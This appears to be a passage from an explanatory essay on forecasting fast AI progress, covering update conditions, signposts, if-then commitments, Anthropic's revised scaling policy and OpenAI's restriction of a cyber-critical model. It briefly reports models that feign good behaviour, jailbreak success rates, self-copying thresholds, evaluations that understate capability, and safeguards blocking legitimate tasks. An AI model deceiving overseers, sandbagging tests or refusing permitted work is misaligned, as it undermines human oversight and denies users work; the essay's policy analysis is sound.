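Both companies now favour more disclosure. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly and has urged its competitors to release similar figures, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes a more valuable plan, because published figures still come from the companies themselves. Anthropic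 will give evaluators from several organisations the kind of inside access that METR has had, although Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed the limits of such access.

Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish without giving away much. They most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether it grew from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

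Their cheapest proposal would also help settle the argument about bottlenecks. Companies would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with both doubled. If doubling the researchers alone gave 40% more progress, labour would matter about as much as in the table above. If it gave only 10%, Thane would be largely right, and even a tenfold gain in labour would speed up the discovery of better algorithms by less than 40%. Managers can misjudge this too, so a stronger version would assign people and chips to teams at random, which is expensive. The researchers suggest using AI agents in place of some people to reduce the cost.

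A forecaster can write a usable condition if outside evaluators have access like METR's. For example, the condition could be that an outside evaluator repeats METR's October 2026 estimate by the end of 2027, using the same method, and finds that AI alone has at least tripled the pace of progress at a leading company. If she thinks this has a 50% chance of happening in the fast scenario and a 10% chance in the slow one, seeing it happen would raise her probability of the fast scenario from 30% to 68%. If the evaluator got access and found a smaller speedup, her probability would fall to 19%. She should also write down that a refusal of access suspends the condition, because a company whose research had sped up that much would have more secrets to protect.

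## Using update conditions in large decisions

Governments and AI companies have to decide how much to prepare for fast progress before they know whether it is coming. An update condition helps them only if it could change what they do and would be met early enough for them to act.

### When a sign is worth waiting for

Suppose the forecaster who gives the fast scenario a 30% chance advises a ministry. The ministry can prepare fully, for example by hardening power grids against AI-run cyberattacks and planning for sudden unemployment, or it can make only ordinary preparations. The table gives invented losses from choosing wrongly:

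| | Slow progress (70%) | Fast progress (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Ordinary preparation | 0 | 30 | 9 |

If the ministry has to choose today, it should prepare fully, even though the forecaster thinks progress will probably be slow. Full preparation is better whenever the probability p of the fast scenario is above 25%, because 10(1 − p) is then less than 30p.

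Now suppose the ministry can wait for the sign from the earlier example, which has a 60% chance of appearing in the fast scenario and 15% in the slow one. If the sign appears, the forecaster's probability rises to 63% and the ministry prepares fully. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 17%, below the 25% line, and ordinary preparation is enough. The ministry can still go wrong in two ways. There is a 10.5% chance (0.70 × 0.15) that the sign appears although progress is slow, and a 12% chance (0.30 × 0.40) that progress is fast and the sign never appears. The expected loss is therefore

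0.105 × 10 + 0.12 × 30 = 4.65

Waiting lowers the expected loss from 7 to 4.65, so the sign is worth 2.35 units. Certainty would be worth 7, so the sign provides about a third of that value, although it removes only about 16% of the forecaster's uncertainty.

The same sign has no value to people whose decision it can't change. An enthusiast who starts at 80% would still be at 65% if the sign didn't appear, and a sceptic who starts at 5% would reach only 17% if it did. Neither would cross the 25% threshold, so the enthusiast should prepare fully now, the sceptic shouldn't, and neither should pay for the test.

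So far, the example has assumed that late preparation works as well as early preparation. Suppose instead that, in a fast world, L units of damage happen because the ministry prepares only after the sign appears. The chance that progress is fast and the sign appears is 18%, so waiting adds 0.18 × L units of expected damage. This cancels the 2.35-unit advantage of waiting once L reaches about 13. The ministry should therefore wait only if it could still prevent more than half of the 30 units of damage by starting late.

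More than three quarters of the loss from waiting comes from fast progress that arrives without the sign. The ministry can therefore reduce its expected loss by choosing a sign that is more likely to appear, even if that sign is weaker evidence. Suppose a lower threshold has an 80% chance of being met in the fast scenario and a 30% chance in the slow one. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.7, but the expected loss also falls, to 0.21 × 10 + 0.06 × 30, or 3.9. Although there are more false alarms, each causes only a third as much loss as a miss.

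### Signposts and triggers

An update condition changes what someone believes, while a trigger commits someone to act. A trigger needs everything an update condition needs, and must also specify who has to act, what they have to do, how quickly, and who may suspend the rule. These details are fixed early for much the same reason as the likelihoods. Once the sign appears, the people who would bear the burden of the response have a strong motive to find fault with the sign.

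Planners in other fields have worked this way for decades. In assumption-based planning, which researchers at RAND developed for the US Army, planners list the assumptions that an existing plan depends on and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they choose a signpost, which is an observable event that would show the assumption failing. They also look for ways to keep the assumption true and for hedges in case it fails. For example, a ministry that plans to train 10,000 programmers by 2032 assumes that employers will still want them. Without estimating the probability of the fast scenario, the ministry could choose two years of falling junior vacancies at companies that use AI heavily as its signpost, and hedge by teaching skills that are also useful in other jobs.

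Adaptive policy pathways, which Dutch researchers developed for water management, also account for how long each response takes. A city can raise its dikes only until the sea reaches a certain level, and after that it needs a barrier. A barrier takes many years to build, so planners set the trigger for building one well below the level at which the dikes fail.

With AI, the same reasoning requires a much larger margin. Suppose an AI with a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous without a protection that takes a year to build. If horizons double every four months, they double three times in that year, so work has to start when the horizon reaches 5 hours. Someone who expected the older doubling time of about seven months would start at 12 hours and, at the faster rate, would have only about seven months to build the protection.

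Groups have also tried to find signposts for AI policy. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, brought about 20 forecasters and specialists together for two days. They discussed four scenarios for 2030, ranked the developments that would lead to each, and matched government policies and company actions to the top twenty or so. They then forecast what the policies might change. For instance, they put the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at either 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards AI hardware. Only five or six people answered a typical question. Nobody promised to do anything if one of the developments occurred.

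### If-then commitments

The best-known triggers in AI are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must either have certain protections in place or delay the model.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise people on building weapons of mass destruction. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches what he calls the tripwire if its advice gives such a person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%. Its developer would then have to ensure that even determined users couldn't get that advice, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what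 the model has learned. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

People with opposite forecasts can accept the same commitment without first persuading each other. Those who expect the capability soon think they will get strict protections soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than testing.

A direct test would mean letting novices try to build weapons, so developers mostly use quick tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. Karnofsky's solution is a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest the tripwire is near. The ministry's lower threshold works the same way.

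He also warns that if-then commitments suit some risks badly. When harm builds up through many small incidents, as with gradual job losses, there may be no clear point at which to act. A company that keeps its promise may also lose to one that made none. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if someone who isn't complying is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes the promise easier to sign, but it can release the company just when keeping the promise would hurt it most.

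### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

By Anthropic's own account, the pledge had worked fairly well until then. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of the new policy that the old one had pushed it to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it introduced the stricter protections that the old policy called for. It has taken such steps as a precaution even when it wasn't certain that a model had crossed the threshold.

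The thresholds were much less useful for persuading anyone else. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and stronger models come out before such trials finish. Some of the protections planned for later levels were also more than any single company could provide. RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

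Competition was another reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could just as well have made it in 2023. Anthropic also said that the situation had not yet arisen, so it changed the rule before the hardest test. That is more honest than breaking its promise during a race, but it means nobody knows whether the company would have kept the promise.

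In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors do. They apply to models that could double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
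| All competitors with such models have strong protections | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

It does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that led it to rewrite the policy.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. An outside review is required only if a report covers a model capable of that doubling and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

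Anthropic has been better at showing its revisions, keeping a public log of every version with the reasons for each change (Anthropic, 2026). In April, for example, it clarified that its doubling threshold refers to AI capabilities as a whole, not researchers' productivity. If the threshold had referred to productivity, its staff's twelvefold estimate would have passed it easily. Because Anthropic recorded the clarification months before METR's visit, nobody can fairly accuse it of changing the definition to escape that result.

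The company has replaced the old requirements with public goals, and it grades its own progress. One goal was to be better by January 2027 at finding ways around its weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October, after comparing its automated system with several months of the outsiders' results. Unlike most AI forecasts, the goal had both a date and a standard of comparison, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result.

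Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments with the change, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because the protections of May 2025 were real. But other companies and governments can't plan around a promise that a company may withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

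Anthropic has since slowed down without any rule requiring it to. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. The decision was commercially difficult because the company had listed its shares only 11 days earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular safety problem had prompted the delay. Under the old policy, outsiders would have learned from a pause that a model was approaching a stated level without adequate protections. They learn much less about what Anthropic has seen from a voluntary pause.

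### OpenAI restricts a critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also protect against those risks during development.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it added monitoring at once instead of waiting for proof. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face attack.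 The monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. Astra had a perfect score on a test of attacking known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recent flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. The company released the model within days but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

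The "if" half of this commitment worked well. OpenAI had written down the threshold in advance, acted on a suspicion, and reached a conclusion in 25 days, whereas Anthropic's biological threshold remained ambiguous. I don't think the companies alone explain the difference, because an attack on a computer works or fails within minutes, while a biology trial takes months.

The "then" half is harder to judge. OpenAI decided that its protections were sufficient based on its own tests, and the framework sets no maximum for the remaining risk. In those tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. OpenAI also uses filters and account checks, so the real chance is lower, but outsiders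 can't work out by how much. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the protections may also stop legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

OpenAI applied the rule again in November. It rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it only to vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Two consistent decisions are a good start, but restricting some uses of a product is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the product. OpenAI's longest known interruption was a training pause that began in September and ended in October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Companies have therefore shown that they will accept delays of weeks, but nobody has yet seen one keep a commitment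 that would delay it by a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both want rules that would also bind their competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with compulsory testing, outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026), OpenAI wants every developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. An enforceable shared rule would remove the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its pledge.

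### Late signs, interested judges and gamed tests

Clear evidence of fast progress may arrive only once that progress is well under way. A larger buffer helps, and so does starting the slowest preparations now so that only the quick ones wait for the trigger. Anthropic's old policy led the company's security and safety teams to hire early to be ready for the stricter protections. But planners calculate a buffer from the current trend, so it will be too small if AI speeds up its own development.

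Signs can also arrive without anyone acting on them. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what people would have written in 2020 and suggests that they would have wanted a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or feign good behaviour. It argues that models have now done or nearly done everything on its list, so companies should pause. The list usefully shows how standards drift, but its author wrote it after seeing which signs had appeared. People can also have good reasons to change a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stricter protections when a model reached a certain level of skill at surviving and copying itself, because it had concluded that this level didn't require them. Unless a company publishes its reasons before a model reaches the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the threshold because it had learned something or because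 the change was convenient.

The people who run the tests often work for the company that would lose money if a model crossed a threshold. A half-hearted test makes any model look weaker, so they can get the result they want without lying. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. One remedy is to make the company argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, as Anthropic has had to do since October 2024, so that a lack of evidence no longer counts in the model's favor. But the company still judges its own argument. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outside evaluators would be a better safeguard if they could choose their own tests and publish unwelcome results.

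A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it without making anything safer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on a capability limit and not pass it until they can monitor their models better. He suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one measure. But as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out, each company uses different data, and later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A company could end the first stage just short of the limit and spend the rest of its computing power on later stages. Pachocki accepts that companies would need to combine several measures.

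Anthropic has dropped most of its lists of required controls and now requires a strong argument that a model is safe. A company can't meet that requirement as easily by ticking boxes, but it can stretch an argument more easily than a list. It would be safer to use both a fixed rule and judgment. Restrictions would start automatically when a simple measure reached a set number, and an independent judge would decide when they could end.

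### Actions that suit either speed

Other advisers prefer actions that do reasonably well whether progress is fast or slow. Suppose the ministry has a moderate programme that costs 2 units if progress is slow and limits the loss to 10 if it is fast. The expected loss is 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 10, or 4.4, which is slightly better than waiting for the original sign. If the ministry had to choose today, the moderate programme would be the best of the three options for anyone who puts the chance of fast progress between about 9% and 44%. People whose estimates fall in that range can agree on what to do even if they still disagree about speed.

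If the ministry could switch from the moderate programme to full preparation at no extra cost when the sign appeared, its expected loss would fall to 3.44. The sign would still be worth about 1 unit, instead of 2.35.

In the article they wrote together for Asterisk, the authors of AI 2027 and of "AI as Normal Technology" list policies that they support despite their disagreement about the coming decades:

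- research on alignment, and on ways to control AI that work even if alignment fails;
- keeping today's AI from running critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making, on its own;
- openness about safety measures, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers;
- government experts who can follow what AI companies are doing;
- the spread of useful AI products, which also gives defenders practice with them;
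- a watch for rapid gains in capability that a company keeps secret.

Several of these would also make signs more useful. A government with its own experts and a right to audit is more likely to notice fast progress, and to notice it sooner, so the ministry would miss fewer real alarms and have more time to respond. Spending on audits therefore also improves the update conditions.

Two sides can agree on a list and still disagree about how much to spend on each item. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as one helpful measure among several, while AI 2027 predicts that other ways of controlling AI will fail as it becomes far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore consider an alignment research budget generous when the other side thinks it far too small.

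For some of the largest decisions, there is also no option that works well whether progress is fast or slow. Delaying the next generation of models by a year could prevent a disaster if progress is fast, but would give up a year of medical and economic benefits for little gain if it is slow. For a decision like that, it is worth agreeing in advance on a trigger and on someone not employed by the companies to judge whether it has been met.
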